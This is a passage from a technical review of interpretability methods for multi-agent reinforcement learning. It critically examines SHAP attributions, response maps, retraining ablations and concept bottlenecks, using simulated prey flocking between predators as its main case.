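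The network itself may also treat the two axes differently. The prey observe positions along fixed axes, and nothing in the training described forces a policy to treat them alike. Rotating every recorded observation and background sample by 90 degrees and recalculating the scores would help to test this. If the network treats the axes alike, the two scores should swap. If they do not, the network has learned to treat the axes differently without any corresponding difference in the environment.

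When researchers average an input's scores over many moments, positive and negative scores can cancel. For example, the animal turns right when a predator is on its left and left when one is on its right. Beechey and colleagues prove that, in the conditional version, every input's contribution to the probability of an action averages exactly zero over the states that the agent visits. Researchers therefore have to rank inputs by the size of their scores or their spread.

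For acceleration, all the scores were small, including that of the predator's position. SHAP scores measure how much each input contributes to departures from the average output, so if an animal always pushed at full strength, every input would score zero, however much the animal depended on moving fast. The penalty for pushing is very small compared with the penalty for being touched, so prey have little reason to push less. Mi and colleagues then fixed the trained prey's acceleration at its maximum, and the prey still formed compact groups. The prey therefore don't need to adjust how hard they push to gather, though they may well need to keep moving.

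### Whose positions did the experimenters remove?

An input's score for one output does not show whether the flock's coordination depends on that input, so Mi and colleagues ran the retraining experiments described earlier. The prey still aligned without their neighbours' headings but lost all coordination without relative positions. They conclude that relative position, not heading, is the critical feature for coordination.

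The reported tests used 20 random seeds, which set the chance elements of a simulation. If each seed was used for a separate training run, the results are unlikely to be an accident of one run. But if the seeds only varied the starting arrangement for one retrained policy, another training run might have given different results.

A larger gap is that Mi and colleagues do not say whether they masked the relative positions of predators, of other prey or of both in the prey's observations. The meaning of the result depends on which.

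| Positions masked | What prey could still locate | What the loss of coordination would show |
|---|---|---|
| Predators' | Neighbours | Prey must locate predators to coordinate, which says nothing about attraction |
| Neighbours' | Predators | Prey must locate each other to coordinate |
| Both | Neither | Prey need at least one of the two, and possibly only the predators' |

Masking only the neighbours' positions would give the best evidence of a social response, and would be equivalent to Chaturvedi and colleagues' test in which foragers could no longer sense each other. If the predators' positions were masked too, a change in behaviour could still partly reflect a social response, but the experiment could not separate this from the effect of losing information about predators. Mi and colleagues designed the ablation to check their SHAP result, which concerns the nearest predator, so they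 probably masked at least the predators' positions. If so, the experiment does not establish that prey are attracted to each other.

### Retraining produces a different network

Retraining agents without an input tests only whether they can learn a behaviour without it. Prey still aligned when retrained without their neighbours' headings, so they do not need to observe headings to learn alignment. But the original prey may still have relied heavily on headings, while the retrained prey found another way to align, such as fleeing from the same predator in the same direction.

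A failure after retraining is also ambiguous. Beechey and colleagues decided against using retrained policies to define $v(S)$, noting that learning may not settle when an agent sees only part of its situation, and that a policy trained on fewer inputs solves a different problem. The difference is greater with many agents, because retraining all the prey also changes how each one's neighbours behave. Coordination might disappear because the prey can't use their neighbours' positions, or because the neighbours no longer behave in a way that makes those positions useful.

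To find out what the original network uses, an experimenter could keep its weights fixed, replace the neighbours' headings with headings from another moment while the flock is running, and measure whether alignment falls. Mi and colleagues' acceleration test was similar, but it fixed an output instead of an input. Like marginal SHAP, replacing inputs can create combinations that did not occur in training, and the network may respond oddly to them. Retraining avoids that problem, so the two tests would complement each other. If alignment collapsed when the headings were replaced but returned after retraining without them, the original prey used the headings but could have learned to align without them.

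### Influence on actions and influence on reward

The SHAP scores for turning explain an animal's actions, not how much reward those actions earn. Beechey and colleagues distinguish three things that an attribution can explain: an agent's behaviour, its outcomes (the return it actually gets) and predictions of that return. In their example, a car turns right at a junction because a road sign points right, but the road to the left is just as short. If the car would have chosen at random without the sign, the sign's direction gets a score of 0.5 for the right turn and zero for the return.

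A flocking prey animal could be in the same position. Its neighbours might strongly affect how it turns but make no difference to how often a predator touches it. An outcome attribution would hide the neighbours from one animal in a given situation, let it see them otherwise, and measure how its return changed. That comes close to testing why grouping benefits the individual, which attributions for turning cannot explain. Applying SHAP to the critic would not explain it either, because the critic only predicts the return. An animal surrounded by neighbours might have a high predicted return only because groups form where there are no predators.

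Outcome attributions take a lot of computation because each combination of a situation and a set of known inputs needs its own estimate of the return. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train additional networks to estimate these returns and the resulting shares for all situations at once. Mi and colleagues did not calculate outcome attributions for their prey.

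### Credit for agents and for moments

Shapley's players can also be the agents themselves. Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, divide the group's total reward among its members. They repeatedly draw a random subgroup, run an episode with and without agent $i$, and average the difference in reward over $M$ such pairs:

$$\hat\phi_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(r^{m}_{+i} - r^{m}_{-i}\right)$$

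A difference reward measures the effect of removing an agent from the full group only, whereas the Shapley value averages the agent's contribution over subgroups of every size. When both robots in the earlier collecting example go for item A, their difference rewards are zero, but their Shapley values are 5 each, because either robot would have earned the 10 points alone.

In a chase with three predators and one prey, each predator's value followed the number of catches it made. When all the predators had the same speed, the values estimated from 1,000 samples were on average within about 5 per cent of the exact values. When their speeds differed, the fastest predator had the highest value. In another test, six agents harvested apples that stopped growing back if the agents stripped a tree. One agent had a value near zero, and when the researchers watched the episodes, they saw it wandering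 about without harvesting. As a separate check, they removed this agent, and the group's reward stayed at around 450, which confirmed what the attribution had suggested.

The values depend on what replaces a missing agent. Heuillet and colleagues tried having the missing agent do nothing, act at random, or copy another agent's actions. In the harvesting task, the values from doing nothing and copying differed by 73.1 points on average, almost as much as an equal one-sixth share of the group's reward. The researchers prefer to have the missing agent do nothing, because agents that move at random can damage trees and lower everyone's score. Among prey, doing nothing is not neutral either, since a motionless animal might draw predators away from the rest.

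This method is designed for cooperative tasks with a common reward, and it gives only averages over many episodes. It could estimate how much each prey animal adds to the survival of the whole flock, but it could not explain a particular turn. An animal's value to the others also doesn't explain why it would join them.

Mask-based explanation identifies important moments instead. *MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) gives each agent a second network that determines at every step whether the agent follows its policy or acts at random. If random actions at some moment barely affect the reward, the agent's choice at that moment did not matter much. In a flock, this method could identify the seconds when a turn determines whether a predator makes contact, but not which observation caused the turn.

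To test their method, Maliha and Hougen randomised actions at the moments each method had marked as critical. A larger fall in reward should mean a better choice of moments. Reward fell by 15.0 to 16.2 per cent across four tasks with their method, compared with 10.1 to 14.9 per cent with the alternatives. However, they describe their method's falls as the smallest, and in places treat a small fall as a sign of robustness. The figures support the method only if a larger fall is better. Even then, the comparison is uncertain because each method trained its own agents, and some policies may be easier to disrupt than others.

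### Why an attribution is not yet an explanation

The best-known criticism of attribution in reinforcement learning concerns saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims researchers had based on these maps. In all 46, the researchers took the highlighted regions to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. They gave further experimental evidence for only three.

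Atrey and colleagues then tested some explanations of this kind. In the video game Breakout, a player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks and can open a tunnel through it. The saliency map was bright at the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim for tunnels. But when the researchers moved the bricks sideways or mirrored the scene, the brightness did not reliably follow the tunnel. In the game Amidar, the map was bright at the displayed score. Changing the displayed number in four ways harmed the agent's play to different degrees, but the brightness hardly changed, so it was a poor measure of how the agent depended on the score. They conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but cannot establish them.

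Part of this criticism applies less to the prey, because their inputs are already positions and headings, so nobody has to guess whether a patch of pixels represents a tunnel. Mi and colleagues also followed their scores with ablations, which gives their claims more support than most of those surveyed.

Shapley-based methods define exactly what each score measures. Beechey and colleagues criticise earlier saliency methods because some can give different scores to models with identical outputs, but they accept that their own scores do not reveal causal mechanisms or an agent's internal reasoning. In the puzzle game Minesweeper, some unopened squares with mines had negative scores for the agent's return, perhaps because seeing them unopened made the agent more likely to open them. The researchers tested this explanation by calculating each square's effect on the probability of opening it. The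 results supported it, although the test was a second attribution rather than an experiment on the game.

Atrey and colleagues recommend changing the state of the game and letting the program redraw the picture, because altering pixels directly can create images the game would never produce. The equivalent for a flock is to move a predator and recalculate everything the prey observe, including which predator is nearest. Mi and colleagues do much the same with a virtual prey animal in their response maps.

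## Mapping individual responses across space to explain the group

SHAP scores rank the inputs behind a single turn, but they do not show where a series of turns takes the animal or why fifty animals end up in the same place. To show both, Mi and colleagues designed the Agent Response Map (ARM), which plots what a trained network would output at each point in space. They drew maps for prey hunted in a square with joined edges, for prey in a walled square, and for robots that arrange themselves into a shape.

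### How to draw the map

For hunted prey, the procedure is as follows:

1. Pause the simulation and record the position and heading of every predator and prey animal.
2. Place a virtual prey animal at one point of a grid. The real agents cannot sense it, so it does not affect them.
3. Work out what a prey animal at that point would observe, including the nearest six predators and the nearest six prey.
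4. Feed this observation into the trained policy, which outputs a turn, or into the critic, which estimates future reward.
5. Colour the point according to the output, and repeat for every other point on the grid.

In symbols, the map at time $t$ is

$$M_t(\mathbf{x}) = f\big(o(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{h}, \mathbf{v};\, s_t)\big)$$

where $s_t$ is the paused scene, $\mathbf{x}$, $\mathbf{h}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ are the virtual animal's position, heading and velocity, $o$ is the resulting observation, and $f$ is the policy or the critic. In a live flock, every turn changes what the others observe. Pausing the scene removes that feedback.

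Mi and colleagues do not state which heading and speed they gave the virtual animal, or how finely they spaced the grid. The heading matters because the turn an animal should make depends on the direction it is already facing. Suppose one predator is to the west and another to the east. A virtual animal facing north should turn right if the western predator is closer and left if the eastern one is, so the map has opposite signs on either side of the midline between them. If the animal faces east everywhere, it is already running away from the nearest predator on the western side and needs no turn there, but it has to turn round on the eastern side. The midline would show up in both maps, but only the north-facing map would show prey turning back towards it from both sides.

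Mapping the critic also requires choosing an action for the virtual animal, because the critic in MADDPG rates an action together with an observation. The natural choice is the action that the policy would take, but Mi and colleagues do not specify this either.

### The line between predators

In the pursuit task, the predators stayed still until time 100, hunted until time 150 and then stopped again. Mi and colleagues mapped the prey's turning output at times 0, 80 and 146. It changes abruptly along the boundary of the predators' Voronoi diagram, where the two nearest predators are equally far away, so prey on opposite sides turn in opposite directions. When the predators moved, the boundary moved too, and the prey followed it.

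To measure how abrupt the change is, the researchers calculated the map's gradient, the rate at which the output changes with position. It was about 40 near the boundary and below 5 elsewhere, but the figure of 40 depends on the grid spacing. In the 2023 simulation by Li and colleagues, the turning rate could range from −0.5 to 0.5 radians per second. A switch from one limit to the other between points 2.5 centimetres apart gives a gradient of $1/0.025 = 40$. With half the spacing, the same switch would give 80.

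The format of the observation also helps to produce the line. The observation lists predators from nearest to farthest, and the Voronoi boundary is where the nearest predator changes. If one predator is a metre east of another, the first entry in the list is half a metre to the west for a prey just west of the midpoint, and half a metre to the east for a prey just east of it. Even an untrained network would usually change its output abruptly there. The location of the line is therefore weak evidence of learning, and the direction of the turn on each side is better evidence. A map of an untrained network would have been a useful comparison.

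The map has no other strong lines, even though the list also changes abruptly where the second- and third-nearest predators, or two neighbouring prey, swap places. If the gradient stays below 5 in all those places, the turn must depend mainly on the nearest predator, as the SHAP scores also suggested.

A sharp line does not by itself show that agents gather there, because the gradient's magnitude is the same whether they turn towards the line or away from it. For example, a predator that always chases the nearest prey would abruptly switch its turning direction at the midline between two prey, but it would then leave the line to chase one of them. Mi and colleagues therefore also measured how far the prey were from the boundary.

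The distance settled at about 0.05, varied while the predators were hunting, and returned to that level within 30 seconds after they stopped. The test was repeated with four ratios of predator speed to prey speed. When predators were twice as fast as prey, the prey strayed further from the boundary and took longer to return. These measurements are the best evidence for the Voronoi finding because they come from the agents' actual movements in the simulation and do not depend on how the map was drawn.

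The 0.05 can be roughly compared with the distance expected by chance. In a two-metre square with three evenly spaced predators, as in the 2023 training runs, a randomly placed animal would be about 0.2 metres from the nearest boundary. If the same dimensions apply here, the trained prey were about four times closer than chance. With more predators, the boundaries would be denser and the chance distance smaller.

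Mi and colleagues compared the trained prey with three rule-based models: Vicsek's particles, Reynolds's boids, and a 2002 model by Couzin and colleagues in which animals avoid close neighbours, align with those further away and approach distant ones. The models settled about 0.10 from the boundary. After a sudden push at time 120, the trained prey stayed within 0.15 of the boundary and soon returned, while all three models went beyond 0.15. But the models started further away, so a push of the same size would take them past 0.15 more easily. For example, a push that added 0.08 would move the trained prey from 0.05 to 0.13 and the models from 0.10 to 0.18.

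The choice of models is a larger problem. None of the three originally included a predator, and Mi and colleagues do not say whether or how they adapted them. Agents that do not respond to predators have no reason to stay midway between them. A fairer comparison would be an agent that flees the nearest predator, like the TurnAway policy of Hahn and colleagues. If that agent also settled about 0.05 from the boundary, the trained prey need not have learned anything more complicated.

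### How separate escapes can produce a group

Mi and colleagues conclude that agents implicitly learn the geometry of their surroundings and use it as a target. The maps are also consistent with a simpler account, in which each prey flees the nearest predator without representing the boundary. Prey from both sides would then collect along the boundary, just as agents that ignore each other collect opposite a single predator in a square with joined edges.

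Because prey cannot turn sharply, they run along the line instead of stopping on it. Suppose a prey animal at top speed, whose tightest turning circle has a radius of $R = 1$ metre under the 2023 settings, crosses the boundary at an angle $\alpha$ to the line and immediately starts turning back as hard as it can. When its heading is at an angle $\phi$ to the line, its distance from the line is $R(\cos\phi - \cos\alpha)$. Averaged over the whole arc, from $\phi = \alpha$ to $\phi = -\alpha$, this gives

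$$\bar d = R\left(\frac{\sin\alpha}{\alpha} - \cos\alpha\right)$$

For $\alpha$ of 22 degrees, $\bar d$ is about 0.05 metres, the distance at which the trained prey settled. Two animals weaving along the line in the same direction would then never differ in heading by more than 44 degrees, so their degree of alignment would always be at least 0.93. This rough calculation shows that fleeing with a limited turning rate can keep prey close to a line and well aligned, without any response to neighbours.

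Prey can run either way along the line. Those on either side of the point midway between two predators run in opposite directions, towards different junctions where three boundaries meet. In a square whose opposite edges are joined, there are usually twice as many junctions as predators, so three predators give six. Shared escape would therefore tend to produce several groups, unless the predators' positions made one junction much easier to reach than the others. Li and colleagues did observe multiple flocks when they tested fifty prey.

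A much older model shows that escape alone can produce clusters. In *Group Chase and Escape*, Kamimura and Ohira (2009) put chasers and targets on a square grid whose opposite edges were joined. At each step, every target hopped away from its nearest chaser and every chaser hopped towards its nearest target. No rule attracted targets to each other, and two targets could not occupy the same cell. With 100 chasers and 1,000 targets, the targets still formed clusters soon after starting from random positions. The paper shows these clusters in snapshots but does not measure clustering. The model has no neural network and no social response, so the clusters cannot come from a social response hidden in a network.

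The clusters may even have harmed their members. Kamimura and Ohira observed chasers surrounding a cluster and catching many targets at once. As they added targets, the average lifetime of a target rose until there were about 1,000 and then fell slightly, and they suggest that these mass captures may explain the fall. The chasers also seemed to cooperate, although each pursued its own nearest target. Chasers and targets moved at the same speed, so a lone chaser could not catch a target, and captures happened when several chasers closed in from different sides. A target that flees the nearest chaser can end up midway between two chasers, where it is likely to be caught this way. The fact that prey gather on a Voronoi boundary therefore does not show that it is a good place for them, or that they benefit from each other's company there.

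### Circling inside walls

In a walled square, a prey animal may turn to avoid a predator or a wall. To isolate the effect of the walls, Mi and colleagues fixed the nearest predator's relative position at (0, 0) and mapped the critic's estimates for the prey that circled without hitting the walls. The estimates fell towards the walls, and on average they were higher at the prey's actual positions than at the nearest points on a wall.

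The critic's estimates should fall near walls if it has learned anything about them, because each contact with a wall loses an animal 0.1 points. The map confirms that it has, but does not explain why the prey circle. An animal could also avoid the walls by running back and forth, or by stopping in the middle, which would avoid the penalty for moving too. A map of the critic's estimates by position is about equally consistent with circling and both alternatives. A map of turning for several headings would come closer to an explanation, because it could show whether an animal approaching a wall turns the same way wherever it meets one, as circling requires.

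Replacing the predator's position with zeros is also hard to interpret. Zeros would put the predator exactly on top of the prey, which never happens in the simulation because the animals have solid bodies that push each other apart. But zeros also fill empty places in the list. If prey sometimes had no predator in range during training, the network may have learned that zeros in the first place on the list mean safety. If a predator was always in range, the network was never trained on this input. The prey might have been circling because they detected no threat, because they detected a predator at zero distance, or because the network's training didn't cover this case.

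The level of the critic's estimates would help to distinguish these cases. With the 2023 discount factor of 0.95, an animal in permanent contact with a predator should expect a total of $-1/(1-0.95) = -20$ points, whereas one with no predator nearby should expect to lose very little. Mi and colleagues discuss only the difference between the prey's positions and the wall. They also do not mention removing the predator's heading, which is a separate part of the observation and could still give the prey a sense of direction.

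### Robots filling a shape

In the shape-assembly task, robots must spread evenly over a target area such as a star or the letter B. At first, the critic's estimates are highest in the empty centre. As robots fill the centre, the highest estimates move towards the edge. Mi and colleagues also averaged the estimates inside and outside the shape. The inside average started far above the outside average and then fell, while the best tenth of points inside stayed above those outside. The pattern was similar for the letter B when they added random noise to the robots' observations.

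They interpret this as robots learning to explore unoccupied areas. But the reward already required it. A robot earned one point at each step if it was inside the shape, was not colliding with a neighbour, and satisfied

$$\left\lVert \frac{\sum_k \rho_k \mathbf{p}_k}{\sum_k \rho_k} - \mathbf{p}_i \right\rVert \le 0.05, \qquad \rho_k = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi \lVert \mathbf{p}_k - \mathbf{p}_i\rVert}{r_{\text{sense}}}\right)$$

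and otherwise it earned nothing. Here $\mathbf{p}_i$ is the robot's position, the $\mathbf{p}_k$ are the centres of the unoccupied cells it can sense, and $r_{\text{sense}}$ is its sensing range. The weight $\rho_k$ falls from 1 for a cell at the robot's own position to 0 at the edge of its range. The condition requires the weighted centre of the free cells to be almost exactly where the robot is.

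Suppose the range is 0.4 metres and the only free cells are 0.15 and 0.3 metres to the robot's right. Their weights are 0.69 and 0.15, so their weighted centre is 0.18 metres to the right and the robot earns nothing. If a cell 0.15 metres to the robot's left were also free, the centre would be only 0.03 metres to the right, and the robot could earn its point. A robot with free space on only one side therefore has to move towards that space to be rewarded.

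The condition comes from a method that programs robots to do this. Sun, Zhou and Ma (2023), in *Mean-shift exploration in shape assembly of robot swarms*, proposed that a robot surrounded by neighbours and free locations should leave its place and move towards the highest density of free locations nearby. *Mean-Shift Theory and Its Applications in Swarm Robotics* (2025) describes the corresponding velocity command, which gives closer cells more weight and pulls a robot near the edge of the shape inwards. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LAMARL*, then turned the idea into the same reward formula that Mi and colleagues use, and explained that the third condition encourages robots to explore unoccupied areas.

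Mi and colleagues note that their map matches the intuition behind the 2023 method. Since the reward encodes that intuition, the match mainly shows the critic learned to predict its reward. This is a useful check on training, because a different map would have revealed a fault. But it is much weaker evidence of an unexpected geometric discovery than the pursuit map, because the pursuit reward has no term for boundaries between predators.

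The shift towards the edge may also occur because the virtual robot is an extra robot. In Zhu and colleagues' setup, 30 robots assemble, and two collide if their centres are less than 0.2 metres apart. If the robots stood in a square grid 0.2 metres apart, every point between them would be within about 0.14 metres of a robot. A thirty-first robot would collide anywhere in the grid, so the critic should give low estimates throughout the filled area even if it had learned nothing about exploration. High estimates would remain only where there were gaps, probably near the edge. The map would then show where there is room for another robot, which is not necessarily where any of the existing robots would go.

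When Zhu and colleagues used this reward as a hand-designed baseline in earlier tests, the trained robots collided several times and spread less evenly than robots following the programmed method. Across 26 letter shapes, they covered an average of 56 per cent of the area, compared with 58 per cent for the programmed method. A map of the critic's estimates does not reveal such failures, because the critic predicts reward rather than measuring what the robots achieve.

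### What the maps leave open about attraction

The pursuit map shows how the turning output varies with position, but moving a virtual animal changes many things at once. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention, meaning that it is intended to test one factor but also alters others, and they give teleporting an agent as an example. Moving a virtual prey animal ten centimetres east changes its distance to every predator and every neighbour. Once the real prey have gathered on the boundary, turning towards the boundary also means turning towards the flock.

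The map from time 0 partly avoids this problem because the prey are still scattered, so a line along the predators' boundary cannot come from an existing flock. The line shows that prey respond to predators in a way that leads them to the boundary, but not whether they also respond to each other. Even a weak attraction between prey could determine which stretch of the boundary they gather on.

To look for attraction, a researcher could keep the responding animal and the predators in place and move one neighbour instead. *Automated Discovery of Local Rules for Desired Collective-Level Behavior Through Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports maps of this kind for simulated fish that shared one policy. Under the policy for a rotating ball, a fish turned towards a neighbour more than about 1.5 body lengths away, and tended to turn away from one closer than one body length unless it was directly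 in front or behind. At distances in between, the turn depended on which way the neighbour was facing. The researchers calculated attraction by averaging over all the neighbour's possible headings, which makes explicit a choice that ARM leaves unstated.

Those maps also helped to explain the group's shape. Fish trained to form a tall rotating column moved away from neighbours above and below them much more strongly than fish trained to form a flat mill. This makes it hard to accept Mi and colleagues' claims that ARM is the first tool to reveal how agents coordinate to produce collective behaviour, and that "no direct baseline exists". Their map differs from the fish maps in that it covers positions relative to predators and works with an ordinary network. The fish network was specially structured to calculate a response to each neighbour separately and then take a weighted average. In the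 prey's network, the effect of one neighbour can depend on all the others, so an attraction map would have to be repeated for many arrangements of neighbours.

However, the fish maps involve the same circular reasoning as the shape-assembly maps. The fish were rewarded as a group for staying near its centre and avoiding collisions, so one would expect zones of attraction and repulsion. The same map for hunted prey would be more informative, because the prey are not rewarded for either behaviour.

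Both kinds of map can also include situations that were rare in the network's training. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (Duan, He and colleagues, 2025) studied new combinations of familiar elements, such as traffic in which each type of vehicle is familiar but the mixture is not. It found that estimates of future reward were highly unreliable in such cases. In a driving simulation, the network gave unfamiliar combinations much the same values as familiar ones. An ARM contains many unusual combinations, such as a virtual animal alone beside a predator while all the others have gathered in a flock elsewhere.

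This affects some parts of the maps more than others. Prey spend much of their time near the Voronoi boundary, so the network gets plenty of training data there, and they start each episode at random positions, which provides some data from the rest of the square. The critic's estimates are more doubtful for animals pressed against a wall, or for an extra robot in the middle of a full shape. Researchers could count how many training observations resemble each point on the map and leave the poorly covered points blank. They could also start real agents from a sample of the points and compare the returns with the critic's estimates.

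So far, only the team that proposed ARM has tested it, using policies trained in the team's own simulations. Applying the maps to prey trained by another team, with a different order of inputs, would show how much of the pattern depends on details such as the sorted list of predators.

### Moving the boundary while hiding neighbours

Biologists have faced the same problem with woodlice, which gather in dark, damp places. Devigne, Broly and Deneubourg (2011) point out in *Individual Preferences and Social Interactions Determine the Aggregation of Woodlice* that nobody had clearly demonstrated that the animals were attracted to each other and not just to the same conditions. In *Aggregation in woodlice*, Broly, Mullier and colleagues (2012) gave woodlice two identical shelters. Animals that cared only about shade and moisture should have divided roughly evenly between them. In 77 per cent of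 experiments, the woodlice gathered mainly under one shelter, which held almost 80 per cent of the animals when there were 40, 60 or 80 in the arena. If 40 animals chose independently, 32 or more would end up under the same shelter only about twice in 10,000 trials.

Two fixed predators can provide the equivalent of two identical shelters. In a two-metre square with joined edges, predators at (0, 0) and (1, 0) make (0.5, 1) and (1.5, 1) the safest points, each 1.12 metres from both predators. Fifty prey that start at random positions and only flee should divide about evenly between these points. If they choose independently, forty or more will end up nearer the same point only about twice in 100,000 runs. Prey that are attracted to each other should do so far more often. The crowd should also choose different points in different runs. If it always chose the same one, the cause might be a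 bias in the shared network, which receives each animal's own position as an input, rather than attraction.

An experimenter could test the Voronoi explanation directly by moving the predators along a fixed path that sweeps their boundary across the square, once with the prey's information about their neighbours and once without it. The path has to be fixed because hunting predators would react to any change in the prey. If prey only flee, they should follow the boundary equally well and be equally close together in both runs. If they are also attracted to each other, hiding their neighbours should leave them near the boundary but more spread out along it.

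Setting the neighbours' entries in the input list to zero would not hide them properly, for the same reason that it does not remove a predator. Hiding them would require training the policy with varying numbers of neighbours, including none, and with an extra input that marks each place in the list as occupied or empty.

An experiment on whirligig beetles suggests a complementary test, in which some prey can sense their neighbours but not the predators. Romey and Lamb (2015), in *Flash Expansion Threshold in Whirligig Swarms*, painted over the upper eyes of some beetles in groups of 24 and suddenly showed the group a dark disc overhead. The painted beetles could not see the disc but could still feel ripples from their neighbours. When all the beetles were painted, none reacted. One or two sighted beetles caused a partial reaction, and four were usually enough to startle more than 85 per cent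 of the group, so most must have been reacting to their neighbours.

With simulated prey, the experimenter would hide the predators from a few animals and then move the boundary. Those animals would have no information about where the boundary was, so if they kept up with it as it changed direction, they would have to be following the others.

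## Explanations from learned concepts and from measures of the whole group

SHAP scores and response maps relate a network's outputs to its inputs, but they don't show what the network computes in between. For example, a prey animal's turn might depend on how crowded its surroundings are or on its distance from the midline between two predators, and no single input contains either quantity.

A linear probe is a simple way to look for such quantities. As Grupen's thesis *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes it, a researcher records the activity $z$ of one layer of the network and fits

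$$g(z) = w^\top z + b$$

to predict the quantity. If the predictions are accurate for new observations, the layer carries information about it. A probe could help to test Mi and colleagues' claim that prey implicitly learn the geometry of their surroundings, by trying to read off the distance to the predators' Voronoi boundary. An untrained network would be a necessary comparison, because the inputs already determine that distance. Even then, the layer might carry the distance without the policy using it. Chaturvedi and colleagues went further with their foragers, by changing the two units that tracked stored food and watching the behaviour change.

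### Passing the decision through named concepts

A concept bottleneck makes such interventions easier by building the quantities into the network. Grupen, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, proposed a version for MARL. The first part of an agent's network turns its observation $o$ into estimates $\hat c$ of quantities that the designers have named, such as a teammate's position. The second part chooses the action $a$ from those estimates alone:

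$$\hat c = f(o), \qquad a \sim \pi(a \mid \hat c)$$

Training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda \sum_k L_k(c_k, \hat c_k)$$

where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual loss for learning from reward, each $L_k$ measures the error in one estimate, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy counts. The simulation has to supply the true values $c_k$ during training. To find out whether a trained agent uses a concept, the researchers overwrite its estimate and measure how far the reward falls. They don't retrain anything, so all the policies stay the same.

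The thesis reports tests in a cooking game with a shared reward. One kitchen had a full set of ingredients and tools on each side. Overwriting all of the agents' estimates about their teammates ruined the score of one pair, in which one agent brought tomatoes to the pot while the other fetched dishes and delivered the soup. It did not change the score of another pair, in which each agent cooked alone on its own side.

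When the researchers overwrote one teammate concept at a time, only the direction the teammate was facing mattered. The result was the same when the replacement directions were ones that agents had really faced, so impossible inputs did not cause it. But agents retrained without this concept came to depend on whether the teammate was carrying soup. Mi and colleagues' prey may also have found a substitute when retrained without headings.

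This test detects whether an agent uses information about its teammate, which is not quite the same as coordination. An agent that tracks its teammate only to avoid collisions would also lose reward in this test. Two agents with complementary fixed habits could work well together without sensing each other, and the test would not detect this.

Another of the games, Clean Up, rewards agents individually, with a point for every apple they eat, but apples stop growing if nobody cleans a river. The researchers added 0.01 points for cleaning because agents otherwise took much longer to learn to clean. When the researchers overwrote concepts, the rewards of agents 1 and 2 rose and fell together, which suggested that they were cooperating.

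To check, the researchers compared the results of all the interventions and kept only the links that remained after accounting for the others. They found no link between what agents 1 and 2 estimated about each other, but a strong one between agent 1's estimate of the nearest pollution and its estimate of which way agent 4 was facing. Agent 4 regularly left to clean the river, and agent 1 moved in to eat the apples that appeared where agent 4 had been. Overwriting either estimate disrupted agent 1, which then collided with agent 2. The link shows only that two interventions had similar results, so the conclusion that agent 1 exploited agent 4 also depends on what the researchers saw the agents do.

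Grupen and colleagues report that policies with a bottleneck performed as well as ordinary ones. Their interventions mainly explain what a policy computes, and have not been tried by them on flocking agents. Li and colleagues' prey already receive named positions and headings, so a bottleneck made of those would only copy the input. The bottleneck would need derived concepts, such as the number of prey within half a metre.

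An experimenter could then overwrite one animal's estimate of crowding and count how often predators touched it. Because the reward is individual, this would measure how much the animal benefits from knowing about its neighbours. It would leave out the benefit of having neighbours at all, since dilution protects an animal whether or not it can sense them.

### Concepts that the network discovers

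Naming concepts in advance limits the explanation to ideas that the designers already have. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, let the network form its own concepts and named them afterwards. Their method, ELV, also gives each agent a summary of what the whole team has observed. It works as follows:

1. A network with memory condenses the agent's past observations and actions.
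2. The result feeds 16 concept slots. Each slot estimates the probability $p_k$ that its concept is present and blends two learned lists of numbers, one for presence and one for absence: $c_k = p_k c_k^{+} + (1-p_k)\,c_k^{-}$.
3. Another network compresses the concepts of all the agents into a summary of 32 numbers, $z$. During training, it has to reconstruct the full state of the game from $z$.
4. The summary gives each concept two weights, $\alpha_k$ for its relevance to the overall situation and $\beta_k$ for its relevance in combination with teammates' concepts.

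The estimated return of each action then depends only on the weighted concepts:

$$Q = w\sum_k (\alpha_k + \beta_k)\,c_k + b$$

During training, each agent must also reconstruct its own observation from its concepts, which ties the concepts to things it can sense. Agents receive a bonus when their next concepts are hard to predict, and this bonus shrinks as training continues.

Sun and colleagues tested ELV on a foraging game in which agents combine their skill levels to collect food, and on battles in the video game StarCraft II. Agents shared a team reward in both. ELV matched or beat the established methods. On a difficult map where eight units face nine, it won more than 90 per cent of battles.

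That does not rule out a loss of performance from the bottleneck itself, because ELV's agents also pool their concepts while they play, not only during training, and get the exploration bonus. Removing the bonus or cutting the number of slots to eight sharply reduced performance on that same map. Measuring the bottleneck's effect would require comparing ELV with an ordinary network that had the same shared summary and bonus. Pooling may also explain why ELV did about equally well in the foraging game whether agents could see two, four or eight cells.

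The best evidence that the concepts matter comes from switching them off. In a battle of three units against five, the unmodified team won every game. Sun and colleagues then forced one slot at a time to "absent" and played ten games for each. The team lost all ten games when the missing slot was the one named for enemy 3 or the one for the agent's own state. It won nine of ten when the missing slot was either of those named for teammates.

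The concepts therefore affect play, but this is little evidence that they explain coordination. The teammate slots mattered least, and nine wins in ten games are compatible with a true win rate from about 55 to nearly 100 per cent. The slots' names are also uncertain. Sun and colleagues matched each type of observation to a single slot, and this matching would look neat even if a slot carried several kinds of information. The five enemies were all of the same type, yet the team won seven games in ten without the slot for enemy 5. The slot for enemy 3 may therefore contain more than information about enemy 3.

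Like the earlier bottleneck, ELV addresses what the network computes. Sun and colleagues did not test it on flocking agents. Using it on a flock would give every animal a summary of the whole group, whereas Li and colleagues' prey sense at most six neighbours.

### What changed as a language model learned Diplomacy

A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts in a network that has no bottleneck. It expands the activity $x$ of a layer into a much longer list of features $z$, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

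$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W x + b), \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \beta \sum_k |z_k|$$

Here $\hat x$ is the rebuilt activity, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The last term penalises active features, so only a few are active at any moment. Many of the features correspond to something a person can name, such as references to royalty.

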